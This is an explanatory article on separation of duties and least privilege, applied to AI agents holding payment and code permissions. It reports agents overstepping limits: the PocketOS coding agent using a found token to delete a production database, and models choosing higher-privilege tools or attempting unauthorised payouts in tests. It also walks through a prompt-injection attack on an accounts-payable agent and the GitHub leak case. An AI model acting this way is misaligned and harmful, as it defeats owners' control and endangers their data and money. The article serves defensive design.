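# Access control and separation of duties for autonomous software agents

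## What are separation of duties, least privilege and entitlement review?

Separation of duties, least privilege and entitlement review are controls that limit how much damage one person can do, by fraud or by mistake, with the access their job gives them. Separation of duties (many accountants write "segregation") requires two or more people for a sensitive task, so that, for example, nobody can both start and complete a payment. Least privilege means that each person has only the access their work needs, and only for as long as they need it. In an entitlement review, which most companies call an access review, an accountable manager regularly checks, at set intervals, a list of who has what access and confirms or removes each item. Separation of duties is an old bookkeeping practice, while engineers working on shared computers gave least privilege its usual form in the 1970s.

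Organisations now grant software agents the same kinds of access. An agent is software that pursues a goal by choosing actions and carrying them out through tools, and a language model usually makes the choices. An ordinary payment program runs the same steps every night, whereas an agent told to clear overdue invoices chooses which records to open, which functions to call and in what order.

### Principals, permissions and the entitlement map

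One office is enough to illustrate the vocabulary. Accounts payable is the part of a finance department that pays suppliers' bills, and for present purposes its work comes down to five permissions:

- V: create or change a vendor record, including the vendor's bank account number
- I: enter an invoice
- A: approve an invoice
- P: release a payment
- R: reconcile the bank statement, which means comparing what the bank paid out with what the company's books show

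A permission is the right to perform one operation on one resource or class of resources. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder, gives the example of separate permissions to read and to write. It defines a principal as the entity to which a system grants authorisations, and therefore as "the unit of accountability". A principal can be a person, an agent or a service such as a nightly backup job. If three clerks share one login, the system treats them as a single principal, and nobody can tell from the logs which of them released a payment.

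Large organisations usually grant permissions through roles rather than one at a time. A role is a named bundle of permissions that fits a job. Roles simplify administration because people inherit whatever permissions the role contains, according to *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, the main US government catalogue of security controls, published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The same catalogue entry warns that a role with too many permissions gives everyone in it more access than they need.

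An entitlement is a permission that a particular principal holds, together with how the principal got it, whether through a direct grant, a role, a group, a token or a tool. An entitlement map records the principal, permission and route for each entitlement. A map for a small accounts-payable office might look like this:

| Principal | Permission | Route |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor clerk | V | role "vendor maintenance" |
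| Invoice clerk | I | role "invoice entry" |
| Department manager | A | role "budget holder" |
| Treasury clerk | P | role "payments" |
| Treasury clerk | V | group "year-end clean-up" |
| Accountant | R | direct grant |

The treasury clerk helped tidy the vendor file last December, and nobody removed her from the group afterwards. Every role in the table is sound. "Payments", for example, contains only P, so an administrator who inspects the roles one by one will find no problem. The problem appears only when someone lists all the permissions one person holds, however they were granted.

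### Why one clerk should not hold both V and P

Accountants divide the work around an asset into four functions: authorising its use, having custody of it, recording what happens to it, and reconciling the records with the facts. Ideally, nobody performs more than one. In the example, A authorises, I records and R reconciles. P amounts to custody, because whoever can release payments controls the company's cash. V is harder to classify because it resembles record-keeping, but the bank account number in a vendor record determines where the money goes.

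*Modernizing Segregation of Duties*, which the accounting firm BDO published for an April 2026 webcast, states that the purpose of separation of duties is to stop any one individual from being able to initiate, approve, carry out and conceal a transaction. Concealment belongs on that list because a theft found in the next day's reconciliation is a much smaller problem than one that goes unnoticed for a year.

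The treasury clerk cannot enter or approve invoices, but her leftover V lets her divert a payment without doing either. For example, a supplier sends a genuine bill for $40,000, which the invoice clerk correctly enters and the manager correctly approves. On payment day, the treasury clerk replaces the supplier's bank account number with that of an account she controls (V), releases the payment (P), and then restores the old number (V). The books now show an approved invoice, paid in full. The bank statement shows a payment of the same amount on the same day, so the reconciliation succeeds unless the accountant also compares account numbers. The first sign of trouble is probably a reminder from the supplier some weeks later.

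Taking V away from her does not make this theft impossible. A vendor clerk who holds only V can still change the account number and hope that whoever releases the payment does not check it. Separation gives a second person the chance to notice, before paying, that the number changed yesterday. The thief also no longer controls the timing of the payment, so she cannot restore the old number a minute later. But if the payment clerk releases whatever is in the queue without checking, the company has roughly as much control as it would with one person doing both jobs.

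Banks apply the idea to each transaction, under the name maker-checker (also "four eyes"). One person, the maker, enters the transaction, and another, the checker, confirms it before it takes effect. The two may have identical permissions. Both clerks could hold V, provided that a change of bank details by one waits for the other to confirm it and the system stops makers from confirming their own entries. A company can therefore forbid one person to hold two permissions, or only forbid one person to use both on the same item, and these prohibitions lead to different kinds of conflict rule.

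Small offices often have too few people to separate duties. BDO accepts that full separation is sometimes impractical and points to compensating controls, such as independent review, supervisory approval and reconciliation. For example, the owner can open the bank statement herself each month. This will not stop the first bad payment, but it may well prevent later ones.

All of these arrangements assume that two people rarely collude. If one clerk in a hundred would steal given a safe opportunity, and each clerk's honesty were independent of the other's, only one pair in ten thousand would consist of two willing thieves. A thief can improve those odds by choosing her partner, offering a share, or pressuring a junior who depends on her for a good appraisal. But proposing a fraud to a colleague is dangerous, since the colleague may tell the manager. That danger probably protects the company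 more than the low odds do, and it depends on the second person having a mind and interests of their own. NIST's catalogue describes separation of duties only as a way to reduce the risk of malevolent activity "without collusion".

### From bookkeeping to computer security

Saltzer and Schroeder list least privilege as one of eight principles for designing protection into a computer system. They write that every program and every user should operate with the smallest set of privileges needed to complete the job, so the principle has applied to programs from the beginning.

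Saltzer and Schroeder give three reasons for least privilege. It limits the damage from an accident or error. It reduces the number of ways privileged programs can interact, which makes unintended uses of a privilege less likely. It also leaves fewer programs to audit if someone suspects misuse. In the accounts-payable office, a program that enters invoices needs only privilege I. With only that privilege, a bug in the program can produce false invoices, which the manager may still reject, but it cannot redirect anyone's money. An investigator who finds a tampered vendor record can therefore rule out the program. Saltzer and Schroeder compare the rule to the military practice of "need to know". They also say that none of their principles is absolute. A design that violates one deserves a careful second look, which may show that the violation does no harm.

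The same list includes separation of privilege, which is close to the accountants' rule. A mechanism that needs two keys is more robust than one that needs a single key, because different people or programs can hold the keys, and then no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to defeat it. The paper mentions two existing uses outside computing, which are bank safe-deposit boxes and the system that fires a nuclear weapon only when two people give the correct command. It credits R. Needham with pointing out in 1973 that the principle also matters for computer systems.

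Neither least privilege nor separation of duties implies the other. In a two-person office, the bookkeeper may need both V and P to pay the bills. Her access then satisfies least privilege, but she can still carry out the theft described above. Conversely, a company may divide V, I, A, P and R among five people with no overlap, yet violate least privilege by letting all five read the payroll, which none of them needs to see. Least privilege limits access to what a job requires, while separation of duties limits what one person can do with their combined access, even if the job requires all of it. Least privilege also assumes that somebody can tell in advance what the job will need. When nobody can, administrators tend to grant broad access and plan to trim it later.

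*A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (Clark and Wilson, 1987) brought accountants' practice into the theory of computer security. Most work in the field then concerned secrecy, and the US Department of Defense had drawn up criteria for computers that handled classified information. Clark and Wilson argued that businesses that use computers to run their operations and control their assets worry mainly about the integrity of their data. For example, a stranger who edits a company's list of suppliers can do more harm than one who only reads it.

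Clark and Wilson based their integrity policy on two existing business practices. The first is the well-formed transaction, in which staff change the books only through programs that keep them consistent, much as double-entry bookkeeping requires a credit for every debit. The second is separation of duty. To combine them, the system has to track which person may run which program on which data. For example, a clerk might have permission to run the change-of-address program on vendor records, which does not let the clerk change bank account numbers. Permission to write to the vendor file would be too broad.

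The paper prompted several professional and government bodies to hold a three-day workshop on integrity policy at Bentley College in Massachusetts in October of the same year, according to NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*.

### Access reviews

Permissions accumulate because people change jobs, cover for a colleague on leave or join a project for a month, and nobody remembers to withdraw the access they were given. Access reviews are meant to catch this. At set intervals, the system lists entitlements, and an accountable owner, usually the user's manager or the application's owner, confirms or removes each one.

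The procedure depends on the manager understanding the access being reviewed. Often the manager sees a line such as "AP_MAINT_02, granted December", which doesn't show that the group contains V. Managers also have an incentive to confirm the whole list, because they will hear about it the next morning if they remove a necessary entitlement but will usually hear nothing if they confirm an unnecessary one. The record of a completed review looks the same whether or not the manager thought about each line.

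Even an attentive manager may not have a list that shows the conflict. If vendor records are in one system and payments go out through the bank's own portal, the treasury clerk's V and P appear on different lists, which may go to different reviewers. BDO describes users who have no conflict in any single system but still influence several stages of a process that runs across systems. The firm would also review people who can reconfigure a workflow, change an approval path, or build and trigger bots, because these abilities can create the same weakness as holding two conflicting permissions.

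BDO considers annual reviews important but insufficient, because reorganisations, system updates and temporary access create new conflicts between reviews. In the example, if the company reviews access every November and the treasury clerk joined the clean-up group in December, she can redirect payments for eleven months before the next review.

### Sarbanes-Oxley and the NIST catalogue

Companies listed in the United States were largely free to decide their own internal controls until Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and other large companies. Section 404 of the act required the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates these companies, to write rules with two requirements, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002* (2012). Management must state in the annual report that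 it is responsible for adequate internal control over financial reporting, and the company's external auditor must attest to management's assessment. The SEC adopted the rules in *Management's Report on Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* (2003) and noted in a later rule that they also require management to evaluate the controls.

Section 404 affects separation of duties indirectly. It does not mention vendor records or require duties to be separated, but a company that relies on keeping V and P apart must now be able to persuade an outsider that it does so. For this it needs records it might otherwise never have written down: a list of who holds what, a list of forbidden combinations, and evidence that reviews took place and that somebody acted on them. Producing these records costs money, and the Congressional Research Service reports complaints that the burden is too heavy for small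 and medium-sized companies, which are also the most likely to lack enough staff to separate duties.

The NIST catalogue describes such controls in more detail, giving each a code and a short instruction, often with blanks for the organisation to fill in. Under AC-5, separation of duties, NIST asks an organisation to identify and document which duties of individuals require separation, and then to define access authorisations that support it. The list of duties is one of the blanks, so an accounts-payable department has to work out for itself that V and P belong there. In its commentary, NIST insists on one division, that the security staff who administer access should not also administer the audit functions. Someone with both powers could grant herself V, use it, and tamper with the record. NIST also tells organisations to consider all their systems together, because violations can span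 several of them.

Under AC-6, least privilege, NIST asks organisations to allow users, "or processes acting on behalf of users", only the access they need for their assigned tasks. An enhancement, AC-6(7), covers access review. The organisation checks, at a frequency it chooses, whether privileges are still needed, and reassigns or removes those that are not.

AC-6 explicitly covers processes, but AC-5 covers the duties of individuals, and NIST's commentary on dividing the work refers to "different individuals or roles". This difference matters once software does the work. A further enhancement, AC-6(8), requires an organisation to prevent software it has specified from running with higher privileges than the people who run it, because those people may otherwise indirectly gain privileges that nobody assigned to them. FedRAMP is the US government's programme for authorising cloud services.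 Its *Access Control*, which follows the catalogue as NIST last modified it in May 2026, applies this restriction to all software except what the provider has explicitly documented. An invoice clerk who holds only I, but can ask an agent with V and P to do something for her, is in the position that AC-6(8) describes.

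## What changes when a software agent holds the permissions?

Suppose the accounts-payable office installs an agent to work through supplier emails, and an administrator grants it V, I and P so that it never has to wait for a person. The entitlement map gains three rows, and the objection to one principal holding both V and P applies to the agent as it did to the treasury clerk. But accountants designed these controls for clerks, and the controls rely on several facts that are not true of agents.

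### What the controls assume about people

A clerk normally has one identity. An agent is a program with a credential, meaning a password, key or token that proves to a system who is calling. A company can start forty copies with the same credential on Monday and shut them all down on Tuesday. If all forty sign in as "ap-agent", an investigator can't tell which copy did what, just as when three clerks share a login. If the agent signs in as a person, the log records the agent's actions as that person's.

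Mistaking an agent for its user can also cause immediate harm. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical physician whose agent logs in to a telemedicine portal with basic credentials. The portal treats the agent as a physician and gives it access to every patient record, including a video assessment that the text-only agent cannot process. The agent recommends a diagnosis from the text alone, and the physician overlooks its standard caveat about unused information.

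Roles also work best when duties are stable. The invoice clerk does much the same work every day, so a role can fit her job. A general-purpose agent may need permission V in the morning and permission P in the afternoon, so an administrator will probably give it a broad role. A company can avoid this by using an agent that only enters invoices, whose duties are steadier than the clerk's.

An agent could also misuse its permissions much faster than a person could. A clerk who wanted to redirect two hundred payments would have to edit two hundred records by hand, and somebody might notice before she finished. An agent could finish within minutes, long before the next reconciliation or access review. Asking a person to approve each step helps only if the person reads what she approves. South and colleagues warn of "prompt fatigue", in which users who see too many requests grant them without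 checking them properly.

Fear of punishment is harder to replace. A clerk who steals may lose her job or go to prison, but an agent has no wages or liberty to lose. Its developer may have trained it to refuse to steal, and the training may work well, but the company has to test for that, whereas it could largely assume that a clerk feared prison. The people who deploy the agent can still be punished, which gives them a reason to restrict it beforehand but does not deter the agent when it makes a payment.

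The assumption that does the most damage when it fails is that reading a document does not change whose instructions the reader follows. A clerk may fall for a forged email, but she knows that an email from a supplier is not an order from her employer. A language model receives the company's instructions and the supplier's email as text in the same input, and it does not reliably distinguish them. An attacker can therefore hide instructions in material the agent will read, and the agent may follow them, which is called prompt injection. The attacker does not have to alter the agent's code, model or permissions. If the agent holds V and P, anyone who can send it an email may be able to use them.

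### What agents make easier

Some controls are easier to apply to an agent than to a person. An agent's task usually arrives as text, so the company can compare the request with the permissions the agent then uses. It has no such record of what the vendor clerk intends to do each day. An agent also acts only through its tools, while a clerk can work outside the software, for example by telephone. A gate, which is a component outside the model, can therefore intercept each tool call and allow it, refuse it or hold it for a person to review. An administrator can also withdraw an agent's access as soon as a task ends without causing offence.

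Each of these advantages is conditional. A vague request such as "sort out the Hargreaves account" gives little to compare the agent's actions against. A gate has no effect on calls that bypass it, and an administrator can withdraw a credential only if she knows it exists.

### Whose authority does the agent use?

An agent can sign in to the payments system with its own identity, a user's credential, or a shared service account. If it uses its own identity, the log shows that the agent acted, and an administrator can limit or remove its access without affecting anyone else's, but the log may not show who asked it to act. If it uses a user's credential, it can do whatever that user can do, and the log does not show which of them acted. A shared service account belongs to no person, and several programs use it, so its permissions tend to grow until they cover what all of those programs need.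 It is often the easiest of the three to set up, but it is the worst for an auditor because its log entries identify neither the program nor the person behind it.

A separate identity does not settle how much the agent may do for a particular person. Let G be the set of permissions the company has granted to the agent, and U the set held by the person making the request. For that request, the agent's rights should not exceed G ∩ U, the permissions that appear in both sets. If the office has by now taken the leftover V away from its treasury clerk, the limits look like this:

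| Who asks | That person's permissions (U) | Agent's permissions (G) | The most the agent may use (G ∩ U) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice clerk | I | V, I, P | I |
| Vendor clerk | V | V, I, P | V |
| Treasury clerk | P | V, I, P | P |
| Department manager | A | V, I, P | nothing |

Without limit U, the invoice clerk could ask the agent to put her cousin's bank account in a supplier's record and release the next payment. NIST's AC-6(8) is meant to prevent this. Without limit G, the danger comes from outside the company. If a finance director with every permission asked the agent to enter a batch of invoices, the agent would hold all of those permissions while reading documents written by strangers.

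The rule leaves gaps. If the treasury clerk still has V, the overlap contains both V and P, and the agent can do for her more quickly what she could already do alone. When an incoming email starts the agent, no employee has made a request, so G is the only limit unless the company names a person the agent acts for. The comparison should also use operations rather than raw file access. Otherwise, the change-of-address program would stop working for clerks who cannot write to the vendor file directly.

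For delegation to work across companies, the system that receives a request has to know both who the agent is and whom it represents. South and colleagues propose extending two existing protocols to establish this. OAuth 2.0 lets a user authorise one service to access her data on another, as when a calendar reads her itinerary from an airline. OpenID Connect adds proof of who the user is. In the extension, the user signs in with an identity provider, registers the agent there and issues a signed delegation token. This refers to one token that identifies the user and another that identifies the agent and may describe its limitations. The delegation token should also carry conditions, such as an expiry time or an address for checking whether the user has revoked it, and it can state what the agent may do. The receiving service verifies all of this before it gives access.

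South and colleagues do not trust plain-language instructions to set those limits, because terms such as "sensitive data" mean different things in different contexts. They suggest that a language model translate the instruction into machine-readable rules about resources, for the user to correct and approve. They leave the reliability of that translation to future work. Even a perfect translation would show only that the user let the agent use V, not that she wanted this particular account number in the record.

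NIST has so far published only a draft on identity and authorization for agents, so auditors cannot yet hold companies to it. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper from NIST's cybersecurity centre, outlines a project to adapt existing identity and access management to agents. In it, NIST asks industry and government how organisations should identify, authenticate and control agents that act with little supervision, according to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*. Galluzzo (2026), who co-wrote the paper, reports that it drew more than 600 formal responses in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, the announcement of a talk planned for November 2026.

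### The confused deputy

Long before language models existed, people could use a program's permissions to do things they weren't authorized to do themselves. Suppose the office has an old reporting program that any clerk may run. The clerk enters the name of the file where the report should be saved. The program also keeps a usage log in a protected folder, so the administrator has given it permission to write there. The vendor file is in the same folder.

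A clerk without V runs the program and types the name of the vendor file as the destination. The operating system checks whether the program may write to that file, but never checks whether the clerk has any right to it. Because the program has permission, the report overwrites the vendor records. Hardy named this failure in *The Confused Deputy* (1988). The deputy is the program, which is led to use its own authority for someone who lacks it.

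Prompt injection produces the same failure in an agent that holds V:

1. A thief emails an invoice that looks like a supplier's, with a line saying that the supplier has changed banks and that the agent must update the vendor record before it processes the bill.
2. The agent reads the email as part of its ordinary work.
3. The model produces a call to the tool that changes vendor records, with the thief's account number filled in.
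4. The software around the model confirms that the agent has this tool and that the number has the right format.
5. The tool changes the record, using the agent's V.

Every permission check succeeds, because the agent does hold the permissions. A program that only writes reports can misuse its authority in only one way, by writing a report to the wrong place, but the sender of an email can try to steer an agent towards any tool it has.

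The overlap rule stops some of these attacks. If the invoice clerk asked the agent to process the email, V lies outside the overlap and the change fails. If the vendor clerk asked, the change succeeds, but the agent cannot then release the payment. *DelegateGuard* (2026) presents a system built on a similar restriction, in which an agent that passes work to another can narrow the authority it received but never add to it. The paper also proves that if an agent may send material to a destination that outsiders can observe, no monitor that ignores the content and quantity of what the agent sends can prevent a leak. Under such a monitor, an agent with permission to email suppliers could send them confidential information.

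Researchers at the security company Noma demonstrated such a leak in July 2026 on GitHub, where many companies keep their code. GitHub's Agentic Workflows feature lets an agent read issues, which are messages about a project, and act on them. SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026) reports that an outsider could post one crafted issue in a public project and get the agent to read a private project and publish its contents in a public comment. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) describes the workflow as misconfigured, so the demonstration does not show that every workflow on GitHub had the flaw.

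Reading private code and posting public comments are both ordinary permissions, but they can be dangerous in combination. *GitHub MCP Exploited* describes a similar attack through GitHub's server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting language models to outside tools. Willison, who wrote it, uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of three things: access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions and a way to send information out.

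### What software checks before a tool runs

What an agent can do with its permissions depends largely on the checks between the model's output and the tool. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, examined the public source code of three widely available toolkits for building agents: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which handles payments. He looked for two kinds of check: capability gating, which decides which tools the agent has, and per-call authorisation, which decides whether a particular call may proceed with its specific values, such as a payout to a given account. All three toolkits had capability gating by default, but none had a mandatory check on the values that would refuse a call if it could not confirm that the call was allowed.

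Mellafe Zuvic built a LangChain agent with a simulated merchant account and gave it a fixed model output that called for changing the payout account to an attacker's. The default software made the change. He then sent the same call through ScopeGate, a gate he had written, which blocked it after comparing the account number with a list that the model cannot alter.

Because the output was fixed, it does not show how often real models produce such calls. In a companion test of 27 models, the twelve cheaper models attempted unauthorised actions at an average rate of 60% and the fifteen flagship models at 19%, with wide variation within both groups. In a simulated payment assistant, two of the cheaper models attempted the unauthorised payout in all ten trials when the attacker presented it as a routine finance update. All of these attempts took place in a sandbox, and no money was moved.

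The finding about defaults is the paper's most solid, since anyone can inspect the same code. It does not show that deployed agents lack the check, because a company that builds on a toolkit can add one, and only that company knows which accounts are legitimate. Mellafe Zuvic does not claim that the toolkits contain a vulnerability in the usual sense, and he did not examine Stripe's remote server. The evidence for ScopeGate is weaker. It blocked all 48 prepared attacks and all 29 unauthorised calls from a model that was told why each call was refused, but one person wrote both the gate and the tests. A list of verified accounts also suits P better than V, because payments should go to accounts the company already knows, while V is for recording new ones, which something other than the agent has to verify.

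### How much excess privilege do agents have, and use?

An agent with too many permissions does less harm if it doesn't use the dangerous ones. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents hold back in this way in 544 simulated scenarios. Each scenario offered three lower-privilege tools and three higher-privilege ones. Automated judges and human reviewers had checked that each tool could complete the task alone. To answer a question about a meeting, for example, the agent might choose between a tool that reads the calendar and one that opens the whole workspace, including emails. The lower-privilege tools sometimes returned temporary errors unrelated to permissions. Yang and colleagues counted a case as over-privileged if the agent used a higher-privilege tool within five turns while it still had an untried lower-privilege one.

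Six of the eleven models chose a stronger tool in more than 30% of scenarios. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and below 10% for Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5. GPT-5.2 chose a stronger tool straight away in only 5 scenarios, but in 13 after errors with one modest tool and in 35 after errors with two.

It is debatable whether that last pattern counts as excessive, since a clerk who got errors from two tools might reasonably turn to the administrator's. But the errors were the kind a retry fixes, and temporary errors happen every day in a real office, so an agent that responds to them by using more authority will do so often. Training a model to refuse harmful requests did not reliably help: one model's rate of over-privileged tool selection fell from 68.8% to 62.5%, while another's rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing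 Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, found that labelling each tool with its privilege lowered the rate by up to 19.3 percentage points, though on most models the label mainly delayed the move to a stronger tool.

All of this happened in simulation, with small sets of interchangeable tools. In *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) studied real tools, though not agents using them. They scanned the source code of 2,562 MCP applications from one online marketplace and found code that uses the network in 1,438 (56%), code that runs other programs or changes system settings in 1,237 (48%), file access in 613 (24%) and low-level memory operations in 25 (1%). These applications often run directly on the user's machine with little isolation.

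The figures count the tools that could do damage, not the tools with more privilege than they need. A tool that fetches exchange rates, for example, has to use the network. Li and colleagues also conclude that less popular applications are riskier, because those with ten or fewer GitHub stars (a rough measure of popularity) account for 1,837 sensitive calls. But the totals in that table add up to 2,562, the number of applications in the study, so they almost certainly count applications rather than calls. If so, the table suggests the opposite, because system-level code appears in 45% of the applications with ten or fewer stars but in 43 of the 47 (91%) with between 1,001 and 10,000.

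Scanning applications individually does not show all the permissions an agent holds, because a user may connect it to several. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, points out that an attacker who manipulates the agent gains the combined capabilities of all the connected applications. One application that can read the vendor file and another that can send email may each pass inspection, but together they could let an attacker email the file to an outsider.

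### The PocketOS deletion

A coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car-rental firms use for reservations and payments. No attacker was involved. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page dates the deletion to 24 April 2026. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and its task concerned the staging environment, a copy of the system kept for testing. The founder, Jer Crane, reports in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that it deleted the live database and all volume-level backups.

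The database ran on Railway, a cloud provider. Abdelwahab writes in Railway's own account that the agent found a long-lived token on disk and used it to call Railway's API. According to Crane, the company had created the token to manage its internet domains, but it could also delete production volumes. Managing domains doesn't require permission to delete a database, and the call would have failed if the token had been limited to domains.

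Crane blames the coding tool and the provider, and Railway has a reputation to protect, but their accounts are consistent about what the token could do. Railway also admits that it treated people and programs differently. Anyone who deleted a volume through the website's dashboard had 48 hours to change their mind, while the programming interface deleted it immediately and offered no way to undo it. Railway later recovered the data and extended the 48-hour delay to the programming interface.

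Nobody had issued the token to the agent, so an entitlement map that listed only the permissions deliberately granted to the agent would have left out the one it used to delete the database.

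## How can an agent be given only the permissions its task needs?

The token used to delete PocketOS's database allowed far more than managing domains requires. Whoever issues a credential must decide what it allows, either when the agent receives its role, when a user starts a session with it, when it receives a task, or just before a single call. Deciding later lets the issuer use more information about what the agent is about to do, and so grant fewer unneeded permissions. But it also means deciding more often, and beyond a certain point only software can make all the decisions.

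### One request at four levels

Suppose that on Friday the treasury clerk, who now holds P but no longer V, asks the agent to "pay this week's approved invoices". Invoices 4471, 4475 and 4480 qualify. The agent has to read the list and release three payments.

| Level | Who decides, and when | What the agent may do | Excess that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role | An administrator, when she installs the agent | V, I and P, on any record, at any time | V and I, and P over every other payment |
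| Session | Software, when the clerk signs in, by comparing her permissions with the agent's | P, until she signs out | P over every other payment that day |
| Task | Software that reads the request, perhaps with the clerk's confirmation, before work starts | P for three invoices, until the task ends | Paying an invoice twice, or in the wrong amount, if the grant does not rule that out |
| Call | A gate, immediately before each payment | One payment of a stated amount to a stated account | Little, if the gate checks against correct records |

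An administrator who sets permissions by role has to grant every permission the agent might ever need. An agent that might need to change a supplier's bank details therefore always has permission to do so, even when the instruction comes from a forged email.

At the session level, the overlap rule removes V and I, but the agent still has P after the third payment. If the clerk then asks for a summary of the day's supplier emails, the agent reads text from strangers while it can still release any payment in the queue. Users also widen access themselves. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) describes a user who tires of prompts and chooses "Always Allow" for a file-search tool while working in a sales folder. The permission remains after that work ends and covers the whole tool, which can also search the user's home folder.

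A task-level grant should take the three invoice numbers from the invoice system, because an agent that supplies its own list can add invoices to that list. A gate can also check each call by comparing the invoice, amount and account with the approved record. But if a thief changed the supplier's account number in that record on Thursday, the payment will pass the check and go to the thief.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) also proposes limiting how much of a tool's output reaches the model. Here the invoice list could contain only invoice numbers, amounts and due dates. The agent doesn't need a supplier's free-text note to pay the bill, and an attacker could hide an instruction in the note.

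### Checking each call: Progent

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, built a gate that checks every tool call against written rules. Each rule names a tool, allows or forbids it, and sets conditions on the values in the call. In a simplified form of their notation, the rules for Friday's request might read:

```
allow   list_invoices     when status = "approved" and week = 41
allow   release_payment   when invoice in [4471, 4475, 4480] and amount <= 25000
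forbid  change_vendor
```

When the agent proposes a call, Progent takes these steps:

1. It collects the rules for that tool and puts the "forbid" rules first.
2. It fills in their conditions with the values in the call.
3. It applies the first rule whose conditions hold.
4. If no rule applies, it blocks the call.

When Progent blocks a call, it can stop the agent, ask the user, or return an error message so that the agent tries something else. Progent checks calls without using a language model, so the same call under the same rules always gets the same result, even if instructions in an email led the agent to make it.

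The second rule above is too loose. It would let the agent pay $25,000 against an invoice for $900, so a careful author would pair each invoice with its amount and account. The conditions also refer only to the current call, so a second payment of invoice 4471 would satisfy the rule unless something had removed 4471 from the list after the first.

Office staff won't write such rules by hand every Friday, so Progent has a language model write them from the user's request and the list of tools, before the agent has read anything from outside. The request does not name the invoices, so the first policy might allow only `list_invoices`. Once the list arrives, the model would propose adding `release_payment` for three invoices. If a change would allow a call the old policy did not, Progent holds it until the user or a preset rule approves it. Changes that only remove permissions take effect at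 once. A solver, a program for checking logical formulas, determines whether a change would allow any new calls. An injected instruction might cause the model to propose allowing `change_vendor`, but the proposal has no effect without approval.

The model could instead start with a policy that allows payment of any invoice, then narrow it to three when the list arrives. No one would have to approve the change, but the agent would be able to pay every invoice in the queue while it read the list. Progent's guarantee covers only expansions of the starting policy, so it offers little protection if that policy is broad.

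Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates banking, travel and office tasks and hides attackers' instructions in what the tools return. With GPT-4o both running the agent and writing the rules, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On a second benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents completed about as many legitimate tasks as they did without Progent. A cruder defence, which removed whole tools before the task began, let more attacks through and blocked more legitimate work. An agent that has to email one colleague must keep the email tool, and unless a rule restricts the recipient, it can email anyone.

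In both tests the software approved every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user, so the 1.0% attack success rate depended on how well GPT-4o wrote the rules and not on approval. Its initial rules, without updates, reduced the rate to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the initial rules and every expansion, no attack succeeded, and only 6% of updates were expansions. Most of the attacks that still succeeded on ASB used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled legitimate ones. Better models leave fewer attacks for Progent to block. With Claude Sonnet 4, 6.8% of the AgentDojo attacks succeeded without Progent and 0.5% with it.

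Later papers question how far these results extend. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) points out that runtime checks of this kind remain untested in software repositories, where the documentation often contains real commands. Injected commands are harder to detect there because an agent has good reason to follow some of the real ones. Zabolotnii (2026), in *Trust Is Not a Score*, accepts Progent's guarantee but notes that a call can still satisfy every rule after the facts that justified it have changed. If the manager withdraws her approval of invoice 4475 at noon, a rule written at eleven still allows the payment.

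If an agent passes work to sub-agents, a single policy for the whole task cannot give a permission to the sub-agent that makes payments and withhold it from the one that reads email. Progent can run separately for each sub-agent. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes a system that limits the permissions for the whole task before the agent reads any outside text, then gives each sub-agent permissions within that limit.

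### Computing the smallest set: MiniScope

MiniScope (Zhu et al., 2025) starts from permissions that online services already define. A service that uses OAuth gives each token scopes, which are labels for what the token allows, and some scopes contain others. A payments service might offer `payments.read`, `payments.release` and `payments.full`, which contains the other two and also lets the holder raise payment limits. MiniScope derives its hierarchy from this containment, so nobody has to write the policy by hand. According to *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026), it then uses an integer linear program to find the smallest set of privileges the agent needs.

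In its simplest form, a program of this kind gives each scope *s* a cost *c(s)* and a variable *x(s)*, which is 1 if the agent receives the scope and 0 if it does not. It then looks for the cheapest selection that covers every operation the task needs:

minimise Σ *c(s)·x(s)*, subject to Σ *x(s)* ≥ 1 for each needed operation, where the second sum runs over the scopes that allow the operation.

If the three payment scopes are weighted 1, 3 and 9, an agent that has to read and release payments receives the first two, with a combined weight of 4, instead of `payments.full`, with a weight of 9.

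Which set of permissions is smallest depends on the weight given to each permission, and somebody has to choose those weights. Suppose an agent can check invoice approvals in either the ledger or the manager's mailbox. Neither permission contains the other, and the task needs at least one of them, so there are two minimal sets. If the weights are equal, the solver may return either set, though most managers would prefer one. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes that Zhu and colleagues do not discuss whether the optimum is unique. The same paper reports that when Yang and colleagues built the scenarios for their test of over-privileged tool choice, human reviewers discarded cases where the difference in privilege was ambiguous. Yang and colleagues' error rates therefore apply only to cases where the difference was clear.

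The calculation also needs a list of the operations the task requires, which can come from an agent's plan. If the plan is wrong, the calculation gives the minimum permissions for the planned operations, not for the ones the task requires.

### Predicting permissions from the request

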